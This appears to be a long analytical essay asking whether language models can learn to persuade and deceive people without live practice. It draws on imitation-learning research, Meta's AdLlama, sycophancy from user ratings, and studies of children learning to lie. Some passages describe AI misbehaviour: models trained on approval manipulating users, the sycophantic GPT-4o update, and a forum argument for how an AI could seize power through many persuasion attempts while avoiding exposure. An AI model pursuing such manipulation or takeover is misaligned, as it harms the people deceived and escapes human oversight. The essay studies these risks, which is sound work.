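Ortega and colleagues showed that an imitator can mistake its own actions for evidence about things it can't see. Language models are especially prone to this error because everything in a conversation is words, and a model trained only to predict treats its own lines like anyone else's. When such a model infers what the other person is thinking, it wrongly includes the likelihood of its own lines in the calculation.

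Suppose that half of the salesman's customers in the earlier example are ready to sign. He can see when a customer is ready, and he presses for a signature 90% of the time when she is and 10% of the time when she isn't. A model that copies him and presses will then act as if the odds are 9 to 1 that its own customer is ready, because those were the odds when the salesman pressed, but the true odds are still even. The customer then says she'd like to think about it, which unready customers say four times as often as ready ones.

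| Times she has said she'd like to think about it | Correct chance that she is ready | Estimate if the model pressed once, at the start | Estimate if it pressed before each reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 69% | 69% |
| 2 | 6% | 36% | 84% |
| 3 | 2% | 12% | 92% |

(The last column assumes that the salesman decided afresh each time whether to press.)

If the model pushes for the sale only once, her replies gradually outweigh the mistake. Ortega and colleagues therefore expect the effect to be negligible where the model's observations reveal enough about what is hidden. If the model keeps pushing, each push adds false evidence faster than her reluctance removes it, and the probability it assigns to a sale rises the more she hesitates.

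Copying an experimenter avoids the problem, which arises when an agent copies people who act on knowledge it lacks. The expert program in the five-variable world chose its experiments without knowing the arrows, so its choices carried no evidence about them, and an agent that copied those choices could not be deluded. The expert based its final move on results that the agent could also see. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the remedy proposed by Ortega and colleagues needs an expert available during training to show what he would have done, whereas their own agents needed only recordings.

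Another remedy is to retrain the model on its own actions and their results. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, tested this with a padlock that had 15 switches. Ten had the same correct setting in every game. The correct settings for the other five changed between games, but the experts in the recordings always knew them, so a model trained on the recordings predicted that any switch it flipped would be right. Retraining cut a measure of this error from 1.39 to 0.18. The retrained model opened the padlock hardly more often than before (17.1% against 16.3%), but a model trained without the experts' games opened it only about 0.05% of the time. Nearly all of the skill therefore came from the records, and retraining mainly corrected the model's overconfidence.

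Douglas and colleagues also describe a problem that could matter for long schemes. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows. Three diamonds always win, but a diamond followed by any heart loses. If the recorded players chose at random, those who started with a diamond won only a quarter of the time, so two thirds of all winners started with a heart. A model that imitates winners will therefore usually start with a heart, even though it could win every time by choosing three diamonds.

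Winning somebody's trust over several months in order to cheat her works only if every later step goes right, and most people who try it presumably make a mistake. A model that imitates people, even successful ones, would tend to choose safer ways to begin.

According to Douglas and colleagues, neither a larger model nor more records of the same kind would fix this problem, but repeatedly retraining the model on its own successes would. They prove this for a simple class of games and demonstrate improvement at noughts and crosses. Developers do something similar in post-training, so current models have probably already had some retraining of this kind. Such retraining is a form of practice, which counts against the claim that records alone are enough, but a model can practise a task such as opening a padlock without practising on people.

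### Programs that fail on another player's experience

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report results that look worse for the view. They trained pairs of programs on 57 Atari video games. The programs in each pair had the same design and learned from the same experience in the same order, but only one, the active program, chose the moves. It learned to play, while the passive program generally failed to. In another test, the passive program started as an exact copy of a trained player and continued learning from games played by that player, which had stopped learning. The copy soon got worse in all but the easiest games.

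This happens because a good player rarely makes bad moves, so its records contain little evidence of how bad those moves are. The passive program has to estimate their value and sometimes overrates them. An active program would try an overrated move, lose points and correct the estimate. The passive program can't correct it until it is allowed to play, and extra training on the same data made its performance worse. Similarly, a model trained only on records of excellent negotiators might have no examples of a negotiator insulting a client, and could badly misjudge what would happen if the model insulted one.

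When 10 to 20% of the passive program's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and when half did, the gap disappeared. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that learning to act generally requires some experience of one's own.

These programs, however, were learning to estimate how many points each move is worth, whereas pre-training is closer to imitation. When the researchers instead trained the passive program to imitate the active program's outputs, the gap between the two became much smaller. It closed in some games but remained in others.

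Estimating the value of moves from records can also work if the method corrects for this weakness. Hong and colleagues used one that lowers the estimated value of actions the recorded players didn't take, and their plate-passing program learned from 25 games. More varied records also help. In the Atari experiments, the passive program did relatively better when the active one made more random moves, because the records then covered more mistakes. Text has many authors, including plenty of bad negotiators, so it should cover more mistakes than one expert's games do. But when Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive program a larger store of past play, this mostly slowed its decline.

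### What one conversation can reveal

A reader could correct the discount figures only if the seller's records showed which customers were reluctant. Text chat leaves a record of reluctance more often than selling in person does, because a customer with doubts usually has to write them down before anyone can respond.

A model's questions in a conversation can also draw out information that the records of other customers may lack, such as whether this customer is comparing prices elsewhere. If one argument fails, the model can try another. The campaign experiments in which no feature of an advertisement reliably predicted its effect are a serious problem for someone who must choose one message in advance, but less of one for someone who can change the message after the first reply.

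A model that can detect a customer's reluctance can't predict from that alone how a discount would affect her. If the records don't contain that information either, the model would have to experiment, which is hard to do in one conversation. A seller can't both offer and withhold the same discount to compare the results, or take back a threat. Lying is riskier still, because a customer who catches one lie may stop believing anything else the seller says, which would make further experiments useless.

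The view therefore gives most reason to expect skill where a persuader can make small moves and see a reaction to each. Models should persuade better in an exchange than with a single message, and they should do well without any training on people's reactions. They should also be able to forecast the results of human experiments they have never read about. The view gives less reason to expect skill at a deception that depends on one move the model can't try out beforehand, particularly if the people who have succeeded at it never wrote down how.

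## Two further views, and where all four part

The first two views assume that language models mostly lack practice on people. A third view is that developers may already have plenty of it in the ratings, clicks and conversations their products collect. A fourth is that social skill may matter less than people suppose, either because a system could achieve its aims without it or because nobody can achieve very much with it.

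### Practice may already be plentiful

NicholasKees guessed that good data on persuasion would be extremely expensive. The forum essay *Risks from AI persuasion* estimates the cost. At $20 an hour, $100 million buys five million hours of conversation, or 30 million ten-minute chats, and the paid participants could report their opinions after each one. Detecting a 1-point difference between two pitches takes about 39,000 people per pitch, so 30 million chats would cover more than 380 comparisons. A reward model should learn more from these chats than separate trials would reveal, because it can use all of them at once. The essay adds that persuasion suits machine learning, since an attempt takes minutes and feedback is easy to collect in bulk.

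A company with a popular product needn't pay participants. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a language model called AdLlama to rewrite advertisements. Advertisers had often tried several wordings of the same advertisement, with the same picture and target audience. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which wording drew more clicks, then used it to train AdLlama. In effect, thousands of Facebook users had rated each wording by clicking on it or ignoring it. Because only the words differed, these records came much closer to an experiment than a salesman's transcripts do.

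For ten weeks in 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good examples. The click rate was about 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with the other model, a relative gain of 6.7%. Given the standard error, the true gain could be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%. Better wording may not explain the whole gain, because advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, which gave Meta's delivery system more to choose from.

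AdLlama learned from a single batch of past results and never tried its own wordings on people during training. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of its advertisements back into further rounds of training, so that it could try new wordings and learn from the responses. A company that did this would give its model far more practice than any salesperson gets.

A commenter on the forum essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points out that a system able to simulate someone accurately could also try many arguments on the simulation and keep the ones that worked. But the simulation would have to react as the person would, which leaves open the original question of whether a model can learn to predict those reactions without practicing on people.

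### What a thumbs-up measures

Clicks and thumbs-ups are plentiful because they are easy to collect, but they don't record what a persuader most needs to know. Jiang and colleagues say that purchases are the real goal of advertising, but they trained on clicks because purchases were too rare to give a clear signal.

Training on chat ratings can penalize a model for persuading someone and reward it for agreeing with them. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she is about to lend her savings to a man she met last month. If the chatbot talks her out of it, she may leave annoyed and give it a thumbs-down. If it tells her to trust her heart, she may give it a thumbs-up, even though it hasn't changed her mind.

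OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. Before it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the small number of users who had tried it seemed to like it.

Ratings give even less information about whether a deception lasted. A user who believes a false answer may rate it as highly as a true one, and if she discovers the truth a month later, she is unlikely to change her rating. A model could learn from ratings to avoid lies that people see through at once, but it could not learn which of its other lies people went on believing.

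Developers could collect better data. *Risks from AI persuasion* concedes that what people say straight after a conversation may not be what they believe, and proposes follow-up surveys and longer-term records of how people use a product. These would take more time and money than counting clicks. So deployment gives systems much more practice at pleasing people than at changing their minds.

Practice at pleasing people could still be dangerous. According to *Risks from AI persuasion*, a system needn't persuade people permanently if they trust it more than other sources and come back before the effect wears off. Ratings and repeat visits measure both reasonably well. Some models trained to win simulated users' approval have learned to manipulate those users.

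### Winning without social skill

A clumsy persuader can still win if it knows more than the other person, answers faster or never gives up. Hackenburg and colleagues traced much of AI's advantage over expert humans to the amount of information it supplied. Time with each person could matter too. *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that friends and partners probably influence people's views much more than existing mass persuasion does, and that a shortage of time for personal conversation limits persuaders. A chatbot that people enjoy using could spend an hour a day with every voter, which no campaign can do, and it might change many opinions even if it were no more persuasive than an opinionated friend.

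*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* applies this kind of argument to seizing power. The essay cites Hitler, Lenin and Bonaparte as evidence that a person can take over a country. Most people with such ambitions fail, but a system could help many of them, put more effort into those who made progress, and need only one to succeed. The system could also wait for a crisis, as Lenin did. It would not need a body or practice of its own, because a politician already has a face, a voice and years of practice on people.

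The essay also reports a friend's objection that society pushes back. People notice strange events and adapt to them, which software doesn't do. This is a bigger problem for the argument than the essay allows. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success. If failures cost nothing, a system that made 300 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. But if each attempt also has a 5% chance of exposing the whole scheme and ending it, the chance of ever succeeding is

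1% / (1% + 5%) ≈ 17%

however long the system keeps trying. Halving the risk of exposure would raise this to about 29%. To avoid exposure, the system would have to judge whom to approach and how much to tell them, and that takes social skill. Slight superiority is more likely to be enough where failures go unnoticed, as they might in private chats.

Another forum post, *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, concludes that the most effective method is to bribe or blackmail people and convince them that you will follow through. The people being bribed or blackmailed don't have to agree with what they are doing. This is a good reason to worry about AI systems with money or secrets, but a bribe is closer to a trade than to persuasion, and blackmail is coercion.

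Scale has a limit too, because people have to receive a message before they can accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) account for both steps when they compare the cost of persuading voters with chatbots and with ordinary campaigning. If a chatbot changes the minds of 10% of the people who talk to it, but only 2% of voters ever do, it changes 0.2% of voters' minds. An advertisement that sways only 0.5% of its viewers changes 0.3% if 60% of voters see it. *Don't Panic Yet*, a Knight First Amendment Institute paper, gives the difficulty of reaching the intended audience as one reason people have overestimated generative AI's effect on elections. Reaching people is much easier for a chatbot they already use every day.

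### Persuasion may have a low ceiling

Some forum writers argue that persuasion is less like chess, where better players keep beating weaker ones across a huge range of ability, than like noughts and crosses, where being cleverer doesn't help once someone can play without mistakes. Chess has fixed rules, clear results and little luck, whereas social situations are noisy and people resist persuasion they regard as hostile. They say that beyond a fairly low level of skill, salespeople succeed mainly by finding the right customers and making many attempts. Famous politicians usually rose to power only once or twice, which may show that they suited the moment rather than that they could have succeeded anywhere.

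Skill can be useful even when noise makes it hard to see. A seller who closes 12% of her calls will often have a worse day than a colleague who closes 10%, but over 5,000 calls she will make about 100 more sales on average. People also differ in who can persuade them. If one persuader can win over 20 people in 100, and another can win over a different 20, a system that could imitate both and choose the right one for each person would win over 40. It could therefore beat every human persuader using only methods that some human can use. Choosing the right one is the hard part, and might itself take practice.

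Narayanan and Kapoor think that trained people are already close to the limit of skill at persuasion. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, objects that the limit of human skill need not be the limit of the task. It gives the example of predicting protein structures, where people had stalled at about 40% accuracy and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. Persuasion differs from that task, however, because the people being persuaded can become suspicious.

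Evolution gives another reason to expect a low ceiling. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that our ancestors were probably under strong pressure both to manipulate others and to avoid manipulation, so there shouldn't be many easy tricks left to find.

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the Jean Nicod Institute in Paris, argues in his book *Not Born Yesterday* that people resist persuasion. He argues that they have psychological mechanisms for evaluating what others tell them and rejecting what is false or harmful. According to the book's summary, *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, virtually all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by religious leaders, politicians or advertisers. The University of New England's announcement of a talk by Mercier, *Not Born Yesterday*, gives examples from Nazi propaganda to American presidential campaigns. Mercier told *Reason* that people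 tend by default to resist new ideas.

On this account, credulity doesn't explain why strange beliefs, such as that the earth is flat, are popular. One explanation, from *Risks from AI persuasion*, is that people sometimes profess a belief to show that they belong to a group. The essay suggests that such beliefs are probably easier to change but have less influence on what people do. If so, a persuader could change survey answers a lot without changing behaviour much.

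Mercier's examples of failed persuasion are mostly messages sent to huge audiences at once. Unlike a poster, a chatbot can ask a particular reader why they are unconvinced. According to *The evolution of trust* in strategy+business, Mercier thinks advertising, news and social media have little impact unless they have a credible source and a basis in facts and reason. That exception could favour AI, because a model can produce facts, or claims that look like facts, faster than a reader can check them.

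People's defences may also suit past conditions better than present ones. In a review of the book, Harkness (2020) explains Mercier's point that intuitions about trust evolved when people knew each other for a long time, face to face. When a claim comes from strangers and doesn't fit what people know, they have to rely on whether the argument seems sound. A fluent model can make a bad argument seem sound, and a chatbot that someone has talked to every day for a year may no longer feel like a stranger.

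An average effect can also be close to zero when the effect on a few people is large. A fraudster can make a living even if only one in 10,000 targets falls for the scam. Mercier's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI could persuade a whole electorate, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could persuade one engineer over six months of daily conversation.

### Five points on which the views disagree

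Few of the writers address all five points, so some entries in this table are inferred from a view rather than stated by any writer. The last column covers both versions of the claim that social skill doesn't decide the outcome.

| Disputed point | Influence must be practised on people | Records are enough | Practice is already plentiful | Social skill doesn't decide the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
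| Does human social competence depend on live interaction? | Yes | Not entirely; watching and listening can replace much of it | Yes | Either answer fits |
| Does practice or physical presence make adults more influential? | Practice does; presence helps if it carries feedback | Practice helps, but so does studying other people's results | Practice does; presence isn't essential | *Other advantages:* less than knowledge and time do. *Low ceiling:* only slightly |
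| Do models with little practice match practised people? | No | Yes, especially in text conversations | No, but deployed models have had more practice than they seem to | *Other advantages:* yes, when they know more or work faster. *Low ceiling:* yes, but they don't get far ahead |
| How much do real or simulated reactions add? | Real ones a lot, simulated ones little | Little; they mainly correct errors | A lot, if they measure influence and not satisfaction | *Other advantages:* less than extra knowledge or time. *Low ceiling:* little |
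| Do short conversations tell us about sustained manipulation? | Hardly; it needs practice of its own | Partly; less so if it depends on a move the model can't test | Partly; feedback on long schemes is scarcer | *Other advantages:* they understate the danger. *Low ceiling:* they overstate it |

Models that match practised people are evidence against the need for practice only if the models had little practice themselves. Outsiders seldom know how much feedback went into a deployed model. A match also wouldn't show whether the model understood people or just knew more facts, unless both sides had the same information and time to reply.

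## How children acquire social understanding and learn to deceive

If people learn to deal with others through practice, children who get less practice should understand other people less well. Researchers cannot ethically deprive a child of conversation to test this, but deafness sometimes does so. At least 90% of deaf children have hearing parents, who often know no sign language when the child is born. These children can spend years following very little of the conversation around them. Deaf children whose parents are deaf and sign have someone to converse with from birth. Because both groups are deaf, comparing them gives some idea of what conversation contributes to social understanding.

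### Deaf children and the false-belief task

Most of this research uses the *false-belief task*. In the best-known version, a doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes out. While she is away, another doll, Anne, moves it to a box. Sally comes back, and the researcher asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. To answer "in the basket", the child has to keep track of what Sally believes as well as where the marble is. The researcher also asks where the marble is now and where it was at the start, to check that the child followed the story. Most three-year-olds say Sally will look in the box. Most children start to pass between four and six.

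Meristo and Surian (2025), in *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, review three decades of such tests on deaf children. In the first study, Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal tested 26 deaf Australian children with an average age of ten and a half, and only 35% passed both versions of the task. The two children who had deaf parents who signed did well.

Peterson and Siegal then compared larger groups on three tasks. The first was a story like Sally's. In the second, they showed children a sweet container that turned out to hold pencils and asked what another child would think was in it. In the third, a doll changed her dress while her mother was out finding a ribbon to match the old one.

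| Group | Children | Average age | Tasks passed, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late signers (deaf, from hearing families) | 34 | 9 years 4 months | 1.44 |
| Deaf children who use speech (moderate to severe hearing loss) | 14 | 9 years 2 months | 2.21 |
| Native signers (deaf, with another deaf signer at home) | 11 | 10 years 3 months | 2.73 |
| Hearing preschoolers | 21 | 4 years 6 months | 2.52 |

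The late signers understood false beliefs less well than every other group in the table, including hearing children half their age. The other three groups did not differ reliably. The deaf groups had similar non-verbal intelligence, and their teachers rated their language about equally, so neither explains the gap.

The pattern has held up fairly well. In *Theory of Mind Development in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Individuals*, Martín, Figueroa and colleagues (2025) reviewed 97 papers, 88 of which compared deaf and hearing people. The hearing group did better in 57 of these. In ten studies, deaf people with signing deaf parents scored about as well as hearing people of the same age. But Martín and colleagues rated 49% of the papers as at high risk of bias, often for giving too little information about the participants or ignoring other explanations for the result.

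Some of the strongest evidence that the delay can last comes from Nicaragua, where deaf pupils developed a new sign language after schools for them opened in the late 1970s. Gary Morgan and Judy Kegl showed 22 signers cartoons in which, for example, a boy thinks he has hooked a fish but has hooked an old boot. The signers had to point to a picture of what the boy was thinking about. Ten of the 11 who learned the language before the age of ten passed, compared with four of the 11 who learned it after twelve.

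Late signers may understand beliefs but misunderstand the researcher's question. To rule this out, Meristo and other colleagues used a cartoon with no words. A cat sees a mouse hide in one of two boxes, and the mouse moves to the other box while the cat is away. When the cat comes back and enters a forked tunnel, an eye tracker records which exit the child watches. All ten hearing toddlers looked first at the exit where the cat would expect the mouse. None of the ten toddlers with hearing loss did, although most of them looked at the right exit when the cat knew where the mouse was. The groups were small, however, and other laboratories have often failed to replicate similar eye-tracking results in hearing infants.

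### Language, conversation or practice

Late signers miss several things at once, and only some of them resemble the practice that a language model lacks.

Young children may lack a particular kind of grammar. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (de Villiers and de Villiers, 2025) points out that some sentences can be true although they contain a false statement. "Miriam said that she baked the bread" can be true even if Miriam never went near the oven, whereas "Miriam relaxed after she baked the bread" is true only if she baked it. A child who has mastered the first form can use it to keep track of somebody else's mistaken belief. Three-year-olds haven't mastered it. If a woman says she has found her slipper but the picture shows a mouse, and someone asks what she *said* she found, they answer "mouse".

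De Villiers and de Villiers tested 258 children aged three to five several times over some months. At the start, vocabulary, self-control and the grasp of sentences such as "She thought the box was empty" all contributed to performance on false-belief tasks. By the end, the grasp of these sentences made the main direct contribution. Training studies support a causal role, since deaf and hearing children who practised such sentences got better at false-belief tasks. But two long-running studies of children who speak Cantonese, which barely marks these sentences, did not find that mastering them was a prerequisite.

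Grammar can't easily explain the Nicaraguan result. When the signers retold a silent cartoon, the late learners' stories were about as complex as the early learners', but the late learners often didn't mention what a character didn't know or that one character was deceiving another. Morgan and Kegl had no standard measure of fluency, so they may have missed differences in language. Still, people can apparently learn a language well enough to tell a story in it and have trouble understanding false beliefs.

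A study of 61 deaf children in Estonia and Sweden suggests that children need continued conversation to develop social understanding. Native signers whose schools taught in both sign and speech averaged 6.59 out of 8 on a set of theory-of-mind tasks, almost the same as hearing children (6.56). Native signers at schools that taught only through speech and lip-reading averaged 4.46, no better than late signers. Both groups of native signers had signed at home since birth, so early language alone wasn't enough. But the children weren't randomly assigned to schools, and the schools may have differed in other ways.

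The subject of the conversation probably matters too. Several studies in Martín and colleagues' review found that hearing mothers use fewer words such as "think" and "know" with their deaf children than mothers of hearing children do. In one study, the deaf children whose mothers used the fewest such words did worst on a false-belief task.

Meristo and Surian describe five possible explanations for the delay. Conversation might help a child understand what the tester is asking, trigger an ability she was born with, exercise that ability, or build the concept of belief in the first place. Or the delay might have a neural cause unrelated to experience, as seems to be the case for some blind children. The exercise account sounds closest to the claim that influence must be practised on people, but it concerns practice in understanding people rather than influencing them. A girl whose father asks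 "Why did Grandma think we were out?" is practising keeping track of what Grandma thought.

She could also learn something by listening while her father discusses Grandma with her mother. Meristo and Surian note that researchers regard overhearing as crucial to the development of theory of mind, and that hearing aids and implants don't fully restore the ability to overhear. A hearing child picks up a great deal from quarrels in the next room, gossip at dinner and other people's phone calls. Late signers miss most of this, as well as the conversations they would have taken part in. The comparison between deaf groups therefore can't separate the effect of taking part from the effect of overhearing, because the children who took part less also overheard less.

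Experience that comes late can still improve social understanding. In a study of 43 deaf children aged 5 to 13, some spent six weeks working with cartoon figures whose thoughts appeared in bubbles. Their average score on a three-point false-belief measure rose from 1.15 to 2.08, while the control groups improved little or not at all. Deaf college students improved after four sessions of reflecting on what characters in stories were thinking, while a comparison group who talked about physical processes did not. The trained groups in these studies improved without practising on real people, although a person ran the sessions.

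### Live speakers and recordings

A well-known experiment on infants better separates the effect of live contact from that of a record of it. In *Foreign-language experience in infancy*, Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003) gave American nine-month-olds 12 laboratory sessions of 25 minutes each over about four weeks. In each session, a Mandarin speaker read to the infants and played with them. A control group had the same kind of sessions in English. The researchers then tested whether the infants could distinguish two similar Mandarin consonants, by training them to turn their heads when the sound changed. The Mandarin group was correct about 66% of the time and the English group about 57%. After five hours with a live speaker, the Mandarin group did as well as infants in Taiwan who had heard Mandarin all their lives.

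Other American infants watched or heard the same Mandarin speakers present the same material on a DVD or an audio recording. They did no better than infants who had heard no Mandarin.

This is the best evidence from childhood that a record can fail where a live person succeeds. The DVD had faces and voices, so those weren't enough. It lacked a person in the room who responded to the infant, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of being in the room from the effect of responding. Kuhl and colleagues suggested that a live person holds an infant's attention and gives useful cues, such as looking at a toy while naming it. The infants did pay more attention to the live speakers than to the recordings, which may partly explain why the recordings failed. The skill was also very different from persuasion, and the infants learned it by hearing Mandarin, without trying to speak it.

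Infants in institutions can miss far more than conversation. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project studied 136 young children in Romanian institutions, where a few staff looked after many children. The researchers randomly chose half of the children, at ages between 6 and 31 months, to move to foster families. The rest stayed in the usual care, though some later left the institutions too. Nelson, Zeanah and colleagues (2007) report in *Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children* that at four and a half, the average IQ was about 81 in the foster group, about 73 in the usual-care group, and about 109 among local children who had always lived with their families. The project also found that at three and a half, about half of the foster group had a secure attachment to their caregiver, compared with fewer than a fifth of the usual-care group and about two thirds of the children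 raised by their families.

Random assignment provides strong evidence that family care caused the improvement. But a foster mother gives a child affection, toys and conversation, and comes when the child cries, and the experiment can't show which of these helped. Deprivation also lowered general intelligence, so the children's problems weren't limited to dealing with people.

### A hundred rounds against an adult

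Unlike the studies above, *Young children discover how to deceive in 10 days* (Ding, Heyman and colleagues, 2018) measured whether children could get somebody to believe something false. It used a game that the child could win only by misleading an adult. The children were in China and averaged 34.7 months, just under three years. The child hid a treat under one of two cups while the experimenter covered her eyes. The experimenter then asked where it was. If she found the treat, she kept it, and if she didn't, the child got it. Nobody suggested that the child lie. The children played ten rounds a day for ten days.

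According to Quartz's *Psychologists say kids with the skills to succeed in life are better at lying too*, just over 80 children completed the study. On the first day they pointed to the wrong cup in 12% of rounds, far below chance. The figure rose to 50% by the second day, 64% by the fourth and 84% by the tenth. These figures are averages across three very different groups of children.

| Group | Day 1 | In between | Day 10 |
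|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 35% | 100% from day 2 | 100% |
| Intermediate | 0% | 67% on day 4, 100% by day 8 | 100% |
| Slow | 0% | small gains | 41% |

(The averages imply that about a third of the children were fast and a quarter slow.)

The fast learners had higher scores for theory of mind and for executive function, the set of skills that includes holding back a first impulse. Both are useful here because a child has to realise that the experimenter doesn't know where the treat is and stop herself from pointing to it.

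The differences between the groups are more informative than the overall improvement. Fast learners misled the experimenter three or four times in their first ten rounds and every time after that. Slow learners had a hundred rounds against the same kind of opponent, for the same treats, and still usually told the truth at the end. So the amount of practice available didn't determine who learned. What a child does with her turns also matters. A child who always points to the right cup learns only that telling the truth makes her lose. She has to tell a lie to find out what it would do, and a child who already understands that the experimenter can be wrong has more reason to try.

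The children may have learned less than the word "deception" suggests. A child could learn that pointing to the empty cup wins the treat without thinking about what the experimenter believes, just as she might learn which button on a machine gives a drink. Her pointing would still pass the functional test in *AI Deception*, because it misleads the experimenter and benefits her. However, the jump to 100% overnight and the link with theory of mind suggest that many of the children did have some insight into the other player. The game was also easy to win once a child had the idea, because the experimenter in games of this type goes wherever the child points and never becomes suspicious, as an older brother soon would.

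Gail Heyman, one of the psychologists who ran the study, calls this discovery the first step on a long path. Children still have to learn when to deceive and how to do it without their words or faces giving away the truth, and they learn flattery and selective honesty later.

If feedback from the game matters, children who play without it should deceive less. *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests* reports a result consistent with this. Hai||om children, who belong to a traditionally hunter-gatherer people in Namibia, played a similar game against other children, with no feedback about whether a hint had worked. They distrusted rivals' hints but didn't give misleading ones themselves. The researchers had expected deception because Western children had shown it, so culture could explain the difference as easily as the missing feedback.

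### Teaching honest children about minds

Three years earlier, in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015) had got children to deceive by teaching them about minds. They began with the same sort of hiding game and kept only the three-year-olds who told the truth in all ten rounds. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, they randomly assigned these 42 children to two kinds of lesson.

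One group learned about beliefs. An adult might show a child a pencil box and ask what was in it. The child would say pencils, the box would turn out to hold something else, and the adult would ask what another person would think was inside. The other group did exercises about physical concepts such as quantity. Each child had six sessions, one every other day.

When they played the hiding game again, the children who had learned about beliefs began to deceive consistently. Children in the other group were significantly less likely to do so. The difference lasted more than a month.

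During the lessons, nobody had taught the first group to lie or rewarded them for lying. They had learned that a person can believe something false, and they used that knowledge to win candy. This goes against the strongest form of the claim that influence must be practised on people, under which children could learn the effects of misleading somebody only by doing it. Random assignment also provides better evidence of cause and effect than most of the work on deaf children does.

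The children may still have needed feedback. They found out after each round of the second game whether they had won, and the lessons may have worked partly by helping them learn faster from losing. That would match the 2018 study, where children with better theory of mind needed fewer rounds. The lessons were also live and interactive, since an adult sat with each child, asked questions and responded to the answers. Researchers could test whether a recording works as well by repeating the lessons with one group watching a video. Given Kuhl and colleagues' result with infants, it would be risky to assume that the video would work.

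Playing against a person they could mislead led three-year-olds to deceive, and so did learning about false beliefs from a person they had no reason to mislead. A child who had neither experience might well have discovered deception a few months later anyway.

The effects of instruction may also fade. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, trained older children through conversations about more complicated states of mind and studied polite lies, such as those told about a disappointing present. They concluded that understanding these states of mind helps cause such lies, but the effect of the training had faded six months later.

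### Does understanding come before lying?

Both of Ding's studies suggest that understanding minds helps children to deceive. Deceiving people could also teach children about minds, and researchers can look for influence in both directions by following the same children over time. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart, starting at an average age of three years and ten months. The children played the hiding game for stickers. On average, they lied in 4.6 of ten rounds in the first test, 6.2 in the second and 8.4 in the third.

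Understanding that other people can want different things was the only part of theory of mind that clearly predicted more lying later. A child one standard deviation higher in this understanding would lie 0.23 standard deviations more at the next test than a child of the same age and vocabulary who had lied equally at the first. Knowing that someone who hasn't seen a thing doesn't know about it had a similar but weaker effect, as did self-control, though both fell just short of statistical significance. Understanding false beliefs did not predict lying.

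That last result is only weak evidence against the 2015 experiment, in which lessons about false beliefs led children to lie. Only 10% of Zhao's children passed the false-belief task at the first test, so there was very little variation to predict anything with. The positive result has the same weakness. At the first test, 91% of the children already understood that people want different things, so the result rests largely on about nine children who didn't.

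An earlier paper by de Villiers and de Villiers, *Deception dissociates from false belief reasoning in deaf children* (2012), gives better evidence that children can have one of these skills without the other. Deaf children's skill at deception did not correlate with their skill at reasoning about false beliefs. In simple games, at least, a child can evidently mislead someone before she can explain what that person believes.

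There is less evidence that lying teaches children about minds. Children who lied more at Zhao's second test made less progress in understanding how a mistaken belief makes a person feel. Zhao and colleagues did not expect this result and want to see whether it replicates. They also cite an experiment in which training children to deceive improved their theory of mind and executive function. Lying and understanding minds may therefore influence each other, but the training experiments are better evidence than this correlation.

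### Deception before the third birthday

Parents report deception well before the age of about three, when children begin to deceive in the hiding game. *The early deception survey* (Hoicka, Prouten and colleagues, 2026) asked parents about 16 kinds of deception, and the earliest report was of an eight-month-old. The survey estimates from their answers that a quarter of children use at least one kind by 10 months, half by 16 months and nearly all by 38 months.

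Children's first deceptions require little language. Scientific Frontline's *Research shows some babies can grasp art of deception* (2026) lists pretending not to hear "time to tidy up", hiding things, and shaking their heads when asked if they ate the chocolate. By age three, children also exaggerate, leave out information, such as having hit their brother first, and make things up, such as a ghost having eaten the chocolate.

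A parent who sees a baby hide a biscuit may overestimate the baby's cunning. Parents' answers to the survey's 16 questions were consistent with one another, and two parents of the same child usually agreed, but parents and nursery staff did not, though there were only ten such pairs. In a test with 85 children, survey scores were unrelated to performance on deception tasks in the laboratory.

Laboratory tasks also give conflicting results. Jarrett (2013), in *Lying is common at age two, becomes the norm by three*, describes an experiment in which researchers told 65 two- and three-year-olds not to peek at a toy and found that most three-year-olds will lie. Yet in the hiding game, children of almost three told the truth in 88% of the first day's rounds. They had probably misled people before, so what many of them discovered in ten days may have been that misleading someone also worked in this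 game, where the lie was about a cup and the prize was a treat.

This makes it harder to say how much practice the children had. Before a child plays against the experimenter, she may have spent two years denying that she ate things. She has also had feedback, since her parents sometimes laughed, sometimes believed her and sometimes took the chocolate away. And she has had examples to learn from. Parents who said they deceived their children more also said their children understood deception better, although the same parent answered both questions. The 2015 and 2018 studies could not test children who had never practised on anyone, because no such children exist.

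### From children to language models

Even if this evidence made it certain that children need live interaction to develop social understanding, it wouldn't follow that a language model does too, because children and models start with different things and learn in different ways.

A three-year-old has heard tens of millions of words at most, while developers train large models on trillions. The infants in Kuhl's study learned nothing from five hours of recordings, but we can't infer from this what a learner could get from the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes. The live speaker may also have helped mainly by keeping the infants interested. An infant can ignore a DVD, but a model in pre-training has to predict every word. If live speakers help children mainly by holding their attention, a model loses nothing by learning without one.

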